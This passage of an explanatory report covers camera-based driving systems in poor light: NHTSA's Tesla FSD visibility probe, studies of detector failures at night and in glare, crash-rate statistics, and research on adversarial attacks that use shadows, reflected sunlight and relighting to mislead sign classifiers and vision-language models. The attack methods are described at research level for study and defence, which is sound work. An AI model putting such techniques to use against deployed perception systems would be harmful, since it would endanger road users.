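Some evidence suggests that Tesla faced this trade-off. NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss the alert, though Tesla may have had good reasons for the change, such as drivers growing tired of an alarming message in mild haze.

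### Tesla's "photon counting" claim

Tesla says it has dealt with glare at an earlier stage, by feeding its networks the raw "photon count" values described in the first section. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's public statements, including some from an April 2025 earnings call, the company claims a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates camera degradation in glare.

Giving the network raw values has merit. With the pedestrian at 500 cd/m², the road behind at 1,000, and a veil of 30,000 over both, the camera shortens its exposure to keep the whole area from saturating. The top of its scale might then correspond to 48,000. In a finished 8-bit picture with the standard tone curve, the pedestrian and the road differ by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 256, which rounding can nearly erase. In 10-bit raw values, they differ by about 11 levels out of 1,024. The raw values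 therefore give the network much more information about the difference, and it can learn to subtract a smooth veil.

Noise also limits detection. The amount of light reaching a pixel varies randomly, by about the square root of the number of electrons the pixel collects. If 10,000 electrons is the top of the scale, the road produces about 6,500, which vary by about 80. The pedestrian lowers the count by only about 100, so a single pixel isn't enough to tell whether anyone is there. At 100 metres, a pedestrian covers about 80 pixels in a camera like the one above, and averaging over them cuts the noise about ninefold. Detection is therefore possible in principle, if the veil is smooth and the network has been trained to detect such faint differences.

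So photon counting could plausibly make objects detectable in many scenes with moderate glare, but "eliminates" is too strong. Cells that the sun saturates hold no detail in any format, and stronger glare or a smaller object can make the difference between object and background too small to distinguish from noise. Tesla's argument also covers only glare, while the investigation includes fog and dust. Raw values can make faint objects in fog easier to detect, but they can't recover light that the fog has blocked.

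NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 asks Tesla for evidence that would settle much of this. Tesla must explain how the feature works, which computers and software versions use it, and how it performed in tests in poor visibility. For each crash, the company must report whether the car had the feature and whether it would have improved detection. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances are the D in the stopping formula, so publishing them would give readers better evidence about safety than before-and-after pictures do.

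The agency also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its degradation software when it introduced photon counting. The old thresholds may cause needless warnings if the networks can now detect objects through some glare, but if Tesla loosens them too far, the car may carry on without a warning in glare that the networks still can't handle.

### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA also requests the test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", along with all internal messages about the document. Tesla had submitted it earlier in the investigation, and NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

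*Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, published by Playtech, points out that the contents of the Tesla document aren't public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical situation. The title therefore doesn't establish that Tesla knew removing radar was a mistake. Radar would be useful for detecting camera degradation mainly because it doesn't depend on light. If it reports a large object ahead and the cameras report none, the disagreement is a sign that one of them has a problem. But software can discard a valid radar reflection. In the Williston crash, the radar probably received a reflection from the trailer that the software discarded as a road sign. The larger dispute over whether cameras alone are enough belongs with the countermeasures.

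### Tesla's other answers, and events since August 2026

MarketBeat reports that on the April 2026 earnings call Musk said Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings referred to older vehicles. Claims Journal instead reports that Tesla changed the cameras on older vehicles. The first version seems more likely because, according to EVwire, Musk said on the same call that cars with the older "Hardware 3" computer would need new cameras and a new computer to drive unsupervised. Better cameras in new cars would leave much of the investigated fleet unchanged.

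Tesla's other defence is that FSD in customers' cars is a supervised system, so the driver must watch the road whether or not an alert appears. That correctly describes a Level 2 system, and an attentive driver could have slowed down in some of these crashes. NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that the conditions exceeded what FSD could handle. In its letter, the agency asks whether Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate. He posted it in reply to someone who had written that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have less reason to take over when the sun came into view.

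Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The company could request an extension but would still have to submit whatever it had by that date. Failure to respond can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a reply, an extension or a finding, though Tesla may still have met the deadline. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the investigation's first stage were either fully redacted or requests for redaction, so a reply could easily have arrived without the public learning what it contained.

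An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end without finding a defect. These analyses usually take up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which is strongly critical of the company. A decision might therefore not come until September 2027.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla certified them under federal safety standards. The visibility investigation doesn't list the Cybercab, and the defect it alleges is partly a failure to warn the driver. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so software that detects blinding glare has to make the car slow down or stop by itself.

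## How much lighting affects detection and crash rates

The nine Tesla crashes in the federal investigation don't show how much glare, fog or dust raised the risk. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of lighting by testing detectors on pictures and by comparing crash records.

### Altered photographs of traffic lights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, cite the Tesla that displayed the moon as a yellow light as one reason to test traffic light detectors. They applied twelve kinds of change to 36,265 photographs from LISA, a Californian collection, and 10,300 from another, Bosch. Four changes imitate weather (rain, snow, fog and lens flare) and three imitate camera problems (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). The other five recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the traffic lights. Flare doesn't change where a signal is or what colour it shows, so a detector should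 give the same answer with or without it.

Across four detectors and both collections, mean average precision fell by an average of 39.8% on the altered pictures. YOLOv5, one of the better detectors, fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on LISA. The average gives equal weight to all eight combinations of detector and collection, including one that scored 0.057 on the original photographs. A loosely placed box also lowers the score, even if a car would still obey the light, so the detectors didn't necessarily miss 39.8% of the signals.

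Rotating the signals and adding motion blur hurt detection more than changes in lighting did, with losses of 63.9% and 63.5%. Underexposing the Bosch photographs caused the smallest loss for three of the four detectors.

The lens flare, the change most like low sun, was a layer added in Photoshop. Graduate students checked the altered LISA pictures and judged 27.9% unnatural on average. The share was under 10% for the two exposure changes but between 32% and 56% for the group of changes that includes flare. The original detectors' performance dropped less once the team removed the unnatural pictures. The overexposed pictures looked realistic but were probably too easy a test, because the team raised the lightness of finished pictures, which doesn't change hue, whereas overexposure in a real camera can turn a red lamp orange.

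None of the twelve changes adds a moon, though one would be easy to add because a yellow disc pasted into the sky shouldn't change the correct answer. The method can catch the kind of false detection a moon might cause, and in some altered pictures a detector mistook a car's rear light for a traffic light.

Lu and colleagues then retrained the detectors with some altered pictures mixed in. Scores on the altered test pictures rose by 67.5% on average, with little change on the originals. A YOLOv5 trained on all twelve changes reached 0.608 on altered LISA pictures, almost its original 0.615. But the flare in both the training and test pictures came from Photoshop, so the detector may only have learned what Photoshop's flare looks like, which makes the result weak evidence about flare from the real sun.

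### Real pictures of night and fog

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used unaltered photographs to train and test five detectors. They trained them on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large American driving collection, and tested them on pictures of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, a Swiss collection. Average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

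The night figure depends heavily on a few vehicles, because the average gives each class of object equal weight:

| Class | Labelled objects at night | Loss of average precision at night, across the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 22–34% |
| Person | 829 | 35–49% |
| Bus | 57 | 77–88% |
| Truck | 22 | 73–91% |

YOLO11m, which scored highest in clear weather, had an overall loss of 54%. The loss would have been 27% if the average had included only cars and people. The 79 buses and trucks account for about half of the overall loss, and some of that may come from differences between Swiss and American vehicles. The study did not include a clear-day test on ACDC, which would have separated the effect of lighting from the effects of a different country and camera.

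YOLO11m missed more people at night, but its reports of people were almost as reliable as by day. It found 55% of people in clear daylight and 36% at night, while the share of its reports that were correct only fell from 75% to 74%. The YOLO detectors' confidence scores also matched their accuracy about as well at night as by day, so a car that monitored only those scores would have had little sign that its detector was finding a third fewer people.

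The fog result conflicts with Taylor and colleagues' finding that an unmodified detector missed 25% of objects in fog. The density of the fog probably matters more than whether a picture is labeled foggy, and both studies used so few pictures that a handful of streets could explain the difference.

### The same road by day and by night

In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) photographed the same scenes by day and by night with little changed except the light. An automated car repeated the same routes at about 9 miles per hour on a closed 69-acre test field in China, passing parked cars in fixed positions. Software paired day and night pictures taken from positions within 5 centimetres of each other, and people removed pairs in which something had moved. This left 9,538 pairs, in which only cars are labelled.

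A YOLOv11 detector trained on general photographs scored 0.316 on the night pictures. After further training on daytime pictures from the same field, which taught it the relevant roads and cars but only in daylight, it scored 0.166.

The team also tried six programs that brighten night pictures before detection. Five of them lowered the general detector's score, even though some made the pictures look much more like daylight. The sixth, SNR-Aware, raised it to 0.363 and raised the day-trained detector's score from 0.166 to 0.550. The second gain is probably inflated, because SNR-Aware was trained on matched pairs from the same drives as the test pictures and had already processed nearly identical scenes. On night scenes from nuScenes, a public collection recorded on ordinary roads, SNR-Aware raised a camera-only detector's score from 0.134 to 0.148.

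The detection results don't include a daytime score, so they don't show how much darkness reduced detection on this field. The lighting conditions were all combinations of streetlights and headlights, with no dusk or low sun.

### The missing test of low sun

No 2025 or 2026 test seems to measure how many cars or pedestrians a detector misses in real pictures of low sun. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) comes close. It compares pictures of one route at different times of day, including direct sun glare at 15:30, but its subject is how cameras set their exposure. One method that favours short exposures handled the glare better than the others. This supports the idea that exposure settings matter, but it doesn't show whether a detector would have found a pedestrian in the pictures that method produced.

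DarkDriving's method would suit the missing test. A car could drive the same westward route past dummies at known distances, once at noon and again shortly before sunset. The sun's position is predictable to a fraction of a degree, so the main difficulties would be waiting for clear evenings and working quickly.

### What the datasets label

Part of the reason is that engineers can't easily find low-sun images in existing datasets. *WTEFNet* (2025) reports that about 20% of BDD100K's 100,000 clips and 17% of nuScenes' 1,000 scenes are from night-time, so engineers can at least search for night scenes. BDD100K also has a single tag for dawn and dusk, but it doesn't distinguish driving into the sun from driving away from it, or an orange sky from a grey one.

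Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, surveyed 78 street-scene datasets and treated illumination as a separate category. Most of the examples are night collections. The exception is GLARE, which consists of traffic signs in sun glare, so it can't show whether a detector misses a pedestrian. The survey also found unbalanced contents and inconsistent labels across the field. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) had to take its real examples of flare from an existing driving dataset, and one of its two groups of sequences consists of flare from streetlights. No major driving dataset appears to label the colour of the sky.

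Dangerous events in poor light are even rarer. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) gives pedestrians crossing in low light as an example of events that driving datasets rarely capture.

An average over a test set with few low-sun pictures can hide a severe failure in low sun. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures with one pedestrian in each, and 50 of them show low sun. A detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in ordinary light and 30% in low sun. Its overall score is 89.7%, only 0.3 points below the score it would get if low sun caused no trouble. Random variation between test sets could easily be that large. Even an engineer who scored the 50 low-sun pictures separately could only estimate the low-sun detection rate as somewhere between 17% and 43%.

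### Crash reports by light condition

The crash reports companies have filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order since 2021 include a field for lighting. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, analysed 2,380 of these records up to July 2024 and found that most of the crashes happened in daylight. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of social media videos of crashes and near misses with driver-assistance systems, shows the same pattern. In its videos, the assisted car was also at fault more often on dark, unlit roads, though the sample includes only videos that people chose to post.

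Most driving also happens in daylight, so we would expect most crashes to happen then even if darkness were much more dangerous. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that incident counts depend on how much and where a system drives, as well as how it behaves. Calculating a crash rate for dusk requires the number of miles driven at dusk, which the federal reports don't include.

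The lighting field has an option for dawn or dusk but apparently none for sun glare, so a crash that happens while a car is facing a low sun may be recorded as daylight.

### The fivefold figure for dawn and dusk

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) report in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* that crashes of highly automated cars were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven cars at dawn and dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79).

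The study drew on 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance cars and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven cars. Its main analysis matched each of 548 Californian crashes of Level 4 cars with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. A statistical model then estimated which circumstances were more typical of the automated crashes.

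The 5.25 is an odds ratio between two sets of crashes, not a ratio of crash rates. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles both in daylight and at dusk, while automated cars have 0.8 in daylight and 4 at dusk. If both groups drive the same share of their miles at dusk, the odds ratio is 5, even though the automated cars are much safer by day and no worse at dusk. The ratio would also rise if automated cars drove a larger share of their miles at dusk than human drivers did. Matching crashes by time doesn't rule that out, because it doesn't measure how many miles each group drove.

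The estimate also rests on few crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement shows that 2.55% of the 548 automated-car crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of all human-driver crashes. Before matching, then, automated-car crashes had about half the odds of happening at dawn or dusk. If the other variables in the model had no effect, an odds ratio of 5.25 would require only about 14 of the 2,740 matched human-driver crashes, or 0.5%, to have happened at dawn or dusk, a tenth of the share among all human-driver crashes. Either the matching selected an unusual group or the other variables account for much of the result.

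Matching crashes by clock time is also a problem because the light at a given hour changes with the season. At 6 p.m. in California it is dark in December, close to sunset in early March and bright in June. Two crashes at the same hour can therefore differ in recorded lighting mainly because they happened in different seasons. The records can also differ because a company employee and a police officer described the same light differently.

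Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, or that shadows and reflections may interfere with them. This is plausible, but they had no camera footage to test it. Some of the automated cars were under human control. In the wider data, a person was driving in 72% of the rear-end crashes in which the automated car hit the vehicle ahead. If such crashes remain in the matched sample, they are weak evidence about the software. Level 4 cars generally carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the figure can't be applied directly to a camera-only car.

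A newer study shows how much such results depend on study design. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared 828 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. By Jang's broadest standard, only about 36% of the automated incidents were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police. Collisions while turning across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human-driven ones, whereas Abdel-Aty and Ding had found turning to be almost twice as typical of automated crashes. Jang considers the two results not directly comparable because the studies define turning and select crashes differently. Jang used lighting only as a control variable, so the dawn and dusk figure still has not been replicated on newer data.

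It seems best to treat 5.25 as a reason to investigate dusk, and not as an estimate of the danger.

### Crash rates by time of day

Waymo has the mileage data that the federal reports lack. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same counties. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes and fewer airbag-deployment crashes per mile than human drivers at every time of day examined. After adjustment for where and when the cars drove, their rates were 82% lower for injury crashes and 86% lower for airbag-deployment crashes.

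This is good evidence that darkness doesn't cancel the advantage of a car with cameras, lidar and radar. It is weaker evidence about low sun, because the analysis groups crashes by time of day rather than by lighting. The periods named in the results are four hours long. If low sun affected half an hour of such a period and tripled Waymo's crash rate during that half hour, the rate for the whole period would rise by only 25%. An advantage of 82% would shrink to about 78%, too small a change to notice.

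Smaller studies are even less likely to detect the effect. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers', by 68%, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. If 5% of those crashes happened at dawn or dusk, as with human crashes in the Californian data, that would be about three crashes. No operator seems to have published crash rates by light condition, let alone by the sun's position relative to the road.

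### Why image tests and crash records can disagree

A detector's score can fall by half at night even if a fleet's night-time crash rate stays low. The image tests use research detectors, sometimes trained only on clear days, whereas a taxi company trains on night driving and adds other sensors. A car also gets many chances to detect the same person. If a detector missed a pedestrian in half of all frames at random, the chance of missing them in 36 frames in a row would be about one in 70 billion. Misses in low sun aren't random in this way, because the same light persists from frame to frame.

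Crash records also include many collisions that the car's vision didn't cause. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times someone hit them from behind. When a human driver blinded by the sun runs into a stopped robotaxi, the collision counts as a dusk crash for the robotaxi, even if its cameras worked perfectly.

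Crash records can also understate detection failures. If a supervising driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the software failure doesn't appear in the records. An operator that keeps its cars off the road in heavy smoke has no crashes in those conditions, regardless of how well its detectors work in smoke.

Better records could close part of the gap. The federal reports include the date, time and place of each crash, so an analyst could calculate the sun's height and direction and count crashes by sun angle. Turning those counts into rates would also require the miles each fleet drove at each sun angle, which only the companies have.

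## Deliberate attacks that use light and shadow

In a deliberate attack, someone changes the scene or the image to make the software err, whereas nobody chose the light in the crashes and street photographs described so far. Researchers have staged such attacks with shadows, reflections and relit photographs, mostly to find out how badly light can mislead a network.

### What counts as an attack

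Let x be an image, y the correct answer and f the network. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct answer, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 1.6 when it is 20%. The attacker looks for

x* = the image x′ in S(x) for which L(f(x′), y) is largest

S(x), the permitted set, contains every version of the image that the attacker may produce. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the versions close to the original by some measure. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace a stop sign with a dog, and the network would be right to change its answer. In practice, many search programs stop at the first wrong answer instead of looking for the largest loss.

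A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, or develops the attack on a different network and hopes it also works on the target. The attacker may want to cause any wrong answer or a particular one.

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who knows everything about a traffic-light detector, can put a printed patch under the light, and wants the detector to read red as green or green as red. They exclude patches that hide a light, because a stored map of traffic lights can reveal the omission, and patches that create a false one, because an extra light would be implausible.

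### From invisible noise to shadows

Attacks differ most in their permitted sets, which this table orders from least to most natural.

| Kind of change | What the attacker varies | Does it happen without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Every pixel, by a tiny amount | No |
| Sticker or poster | A printed pattern on or near the object | Stickers do, but not these patterns |
| Projected image or laser | A pattern of artificial light | Rarely |
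| Reflected light | The place, shape and colour of a bright patch | Plain reflections do |
| Shadow | The place and shape of a dark patch | Yes |

People can't see the pixel noise used in some attacks, and no sky or lamp produces it. The noise often changes each pixel's value by no more than about 3% of the full range, and cameras have trouble picking up such small differences from far away. A shadow changes the image far more, but drivers see shadows on signs every day and ignore them.

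Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, tested how much a simulated shadow can mislead a network that recognises traffic signs. They measured 400 photographs and found that a shaded area keeps on average 43% of its lightness, with little change in colour. A program then darkened a triangle on each picture of a sign to 43% of its original lightness, without adding the bluer tint of open shade. The program could vary only the positions of the triangle's corners, and it had access to the network's scores but not its inner workings.

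The program found a triangle that changed the answer for 98.23% of the test pictures from LISA, a set of American signs separate from the LISA traffic-light photographs in *TigAug*. It succeeded for 90.47% of those from GTSRB, a German set. Each success took on average about 91 tries on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. Fainter shadows worked less well. When the triangle kept 70% of its lightness, the success rate fell to 73% on LISA and 67% on GTSRB.

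The team also cast a shadow on a real American 25 mph sign and filmed it with a camera that moved closer. The network misclassified the sign in all 220 frames and labeled it 35 mph in 95.91% of them. Because the error was so consistent, a car couldn't remove it by taking a majority vote over many frames. But a person had drawn the box around the sign in every frame, so the test shows that the classifier failed, not whether a detector would have found the sign or what a car would have done.

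A shadow from a fixed object returns at about the same time each day. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, Zhong and colleagues chose shadows that would mislead the network at 8:30 in the morning, and the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one case the network classified a 30 km/h sign as 80 for about two minutes, then as 20 for 45 seconds. It classified the sign correctly before and after. A car at 25 mph covers the last 50 metres to a sign in less than five seconds, so even the shortest errors lasted long enough to affect a passing car.

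The method needs one strong light source, so a cloudy sky or several street lamps would stop it from working. The attacker also can't choose in advance which wrong answer the system will give.

### A defence against shadows

Zhong and colleagues retrained the networks on pictures with random shadows. The attack then failed on 41% of the LISA pictures and 26% of the German ones, up from 2% and 10%.

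Wang, Mayor and colleagues did better by adding a map of the edges in each picture to the network's usual red, green and blue channels, and by training on shadowed pictures as well. A shadow darkens a digit and its background together, which leaves much of the digit's outline intact. With shadows of average darkness, the attack failed on 78% of the German pictures, while accuracy on unshadowed signs stayed at about 98%.

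The attacking program ran against the defended network, so the test was fair. The attack still succeeded on more than one sign in five, and the researchers call this result insufficient for a task as critical as reading signs. The defence also did worse against very dark shadows (75%) than against faint ones (85%), perhaps because outlines inside a very dark area become too weak to detect while the shadow adds a strong edge.

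### Reflected sunlight

Most attacks with lasers and projectors fail in daylight because sunlight overpowers them. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using the sun as the light source. Their program varied the position, size, shape, colour and opacity of a bright patch. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, four-sided patches changed the answers of six well-known classifiers about 99% of the time. On 200 pictures of stop signs, the success rate against one network rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons, possibly because hexagons covered more of the sign.

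The physical test was much smaller. The team reflected coloured sunlight onto printed copies of six photographs and took 48 pictures from 2 metres away. The classifiers misread 39 of them (81.25%). With a flashlight in place of the sun, they misread 42 of 48. This shows that the effect can survive a real camera, but photographing a print from 2 metres away is very different from approaching a road sign at speed. The team expects the attack to weaken in fog and rain, and suggests combining cameras with other kinds of input as a remedy.

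### Relighting a whole picture

Shadows and reflections change one patch of a picture, whereas dusk or a street lamp changes the whole scene. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, searched for harmful lighting of this broader kind and tested it on vision-language models. They described the lighting as a few soft-edged lamps, each with four parameters: horizontal position xᵢ, vertical position yᵢ, intensity Iᵢ and radius rᵢ. The brightness that lamp i adds at a point z is

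Fᵢ(z) = Iᵢ × exp(−d² / 2rᵢ²)

where d is the distance from z to the lamp's centre. The light is strongest at the centre and falls to about 61% of that at distance rᵢ. Adding up the lamps gives the lighting for the whole picture. With three lamps, the search had only 12 numbers to vary.

Simply brightening the pixels would have looked crude, so the team passed each lighting pattern to IC-Light, an image generator that redraws a photograph under new light. The search then went through these steps:

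1. Draw 20 sets of lamp settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Relight the photograph with each set and measure how wrong the target network's answer is.
3. Shift the distribution towards the settings that did the most harm.
4. Repeat, up to 200 times.

This comes to as many as 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. The method has three safeguards to keep the pictures natural and the lighting varied. IC-Light has learned how light usually falls on objects, which rules out many impossible effects. The search also penalizes relit pictures that differ too much from the original, as judged by a network whose comparisons roughly match human ones. It applies a smaller penalty when the lamps move too close together, since three lamps in one place would act as a single spotlight.

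The team used 300 photographs of everyday objects and compared the originals with versions under random lighting and lighting found by a search. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of pictures that versions of CLIP classified correctly. The other rows give GPT-4's scores, out of 100, for the models' captions and answers.

| Model and task | Original | Random lighting | Searched lighting |
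|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming the object | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14, naming the object | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, naming the object | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, naming the object | 93 | 67 | 51 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 78.60 | 69.04 | 63.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 45 | 40 | 19 |

LLaVA-1.5's caption scores measure how well its descriptions fit the picture, so a score of 63.73 doesn't mean it described 63.73% of the pictures correctly. The team ran the search against OpenAI's CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses to process images, and not against LLaVA-1.5 itself. They then showed LLaVA-1.5 the same pictures. Random lighting alone caused about two thirds of the drop in its caption score, so part of the weakness doesn't depend on an attacker.

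The relit pictures looked less natural than one would expect from the method. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the originals 3.65 on a four-point scale. Averaged over the four CLIP models, pictures with random lighting scored 2.40 and those with lighting chosen by the search scored 2.15. Most of the drop came from relighting itself, and the search added little. Some of the errors under random lighting may therefore come from flaws in IC-Light's redrawing and not from the light.

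In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a half-transparent coloured triangle to each of the same 300 photographs. This did much more damage than Liu and colleagues' searched lighting. EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell to 36%, compared with 84% under the searched lighting, and LLaVA-1.5's score on questions fell to 24. A coloured triangle looks less like ordinary light than a relit scene does, so attackers can apparently do more harm if they accept a less natural look. The physical tests used 5- to 7-second videos, filmed from a tripod, of objects such as a backpack and a computer mouse.

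Neither study used road scenes, and LLaVA-1.5 is old by the standards of late 2026, so the results can't show how a current driving system would respond to a street lamp.

### Whether such attacks would work on a moving car

Sceptics point out that a car sees the same sign in many frames, from changing distances, rather than in a single cropped picture, and that other software decides what to do with each detection. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this objection with printed stop signs from earlier attacks. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often four detectors found them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The car stopped properly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

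The attacks failed because they worked at distances that did not matter for braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, which was enough for the tracking software to register it in time.

The same measurements show that an average success rate can be misleading. The most successful attack made the detector it targeted miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over nine distance ranges. But that detector couldn't find any stop sign beyond 20 metres, altered or not. Averaging its results for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

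The earlier attacks failed partly because they weren't designed to beat a complete system. Wang, Luo and colleagues designed new ones around the whole car, accounting for how large the sign appears at each distance and where the car has to start braking. This raised the rate at which the simulated car ran the stop sign by around 70%.

Tests on production cars support the sceptics more strongly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers from three published attacks on stop and speed-limit signs and drove four recent car models past them. They tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks prepared on one research network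 and tried on another.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if the team then hid it for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, the chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of creating a sign at each moment has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

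Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and that car had the memory feature. The one car without it resisted every attack. Despite the 28 failures, the two successes are the best reply to the sceptics. In the original papers, these attacks carried over to other research networks only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time, so a product on sale can be more vulnerable to a particular attack than a laboratory model.

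Pavlitska and colleagues tested their traffic-light patches on a research car driving itself on a closed campus in Karlsruhe. Its software combined two camera streams with earlier frames and a detailed map. When a junction had several lights for the same lane, a patch under one of them didn't change the car's decision. At a junction with a single light, the patch barely lowered the software's confidence under a bright, clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the software read red as green.

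When the attack worked, the car continued towards the red light without slowing. Closer than 7 metres, the software sometimes switched back and forth between red and green, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres the software always read the light correctly again, but by then the car couldn't stop before the line. These drives show that the attack is possible on a complete system, but the team gives no success rate for them.

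All three of these studies used printed patterns. The shadow and reflected-light studies tested classifiers alone, so they don't show how a complete car would respond. Some of the sceptics' arguments apply less well to shadows. The calculation about memory assumes that an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at the next, but Zhong and colleagues' shadow misled the network in all 220 frames. A second camera on the same car would see the same shadow from nearly the same angle. Lidar and radar are little help in reading the number on a speed-limit sign. An up-to-date map of speed limits would help more.

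Attacks on complete cars seem possible but unreliable, and the success rates above 90% in the light and shadow studies seem to provide very little evidence about the risk on a road.

### When a shadow stops being natural

Shadows come last in the table because they are common, but people don't necessarily find attackers' shadows natural. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 32 people to rate the realism of traffic-sign pictures from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, and signs with the team's own attack, simulated cracks, rust and fading, averaged 3.66. Laser attacks averaged 2.17 and shadow attacks 1.66. The raters saw simulated shadows on small pictures, and they might have found a real shadow more plausible if they could also see the tree or pole that cast it.

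A shadow could stop counting as natural either when someone chooses its shape or when its shape could not have arisen by chance.

The car can't apply the first test because it can't tell from the image why the shadow is there. A branch and an attacker's piece of card could cast the same triangle on the same sign, but only the card would be an attack.

The second test uses only the image. Irshad and colleagues apply it to damage by judging how closely a simulated sign resembles a collection of real damaged ones. The same method could work for light, but it would require a record of the shadows and reflections that actually fall on signs. Zhong and colleagues measured how dark real shadows are, but not what shapes they take. Poles and buildings cast straight-edged shadows so often that many of the triangular shadows Zhong and colleagues used could probably occur by chance. A white patch of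 sunlight from an office window is also ordinary, but a coloured hexagon centred on a stop sign almost certainly isn't.

A shadow shape that could occur by chance may still be very unlikely to fall in the worst possible place. The search for a harmful triangle took only about 100 tries, but the program used each result to guide its next guesses, so we can't infer that one random shadow in 100 would fool the network.

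It seems best to keep both tests. The shadow's history determines whether it is an attack, while the chance of the same image arising by itself determines whether engineers should expect it without an attacker. To count as an attack, the shadow must also have been chosen to mislead the software. If an architect designs a façade whose shadow crosses a speed-limit sign each morning, but nobody meant to mislead a car, the result is still a natural adversarial scene.

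## Whether natural failures and deliberate attacks share a cause

A branch and an attacker's piece of card can cast the same shadow on a speed-limit sign, and the network then makes the same mistake. It's less clear whether natural failures and attacks have a common cause in general. If they do, training networks to resist attacks should also make them more reliable in sunsets and smoke; otherwise, carmakers need to work on the two problems separately.

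### The argument for one cause

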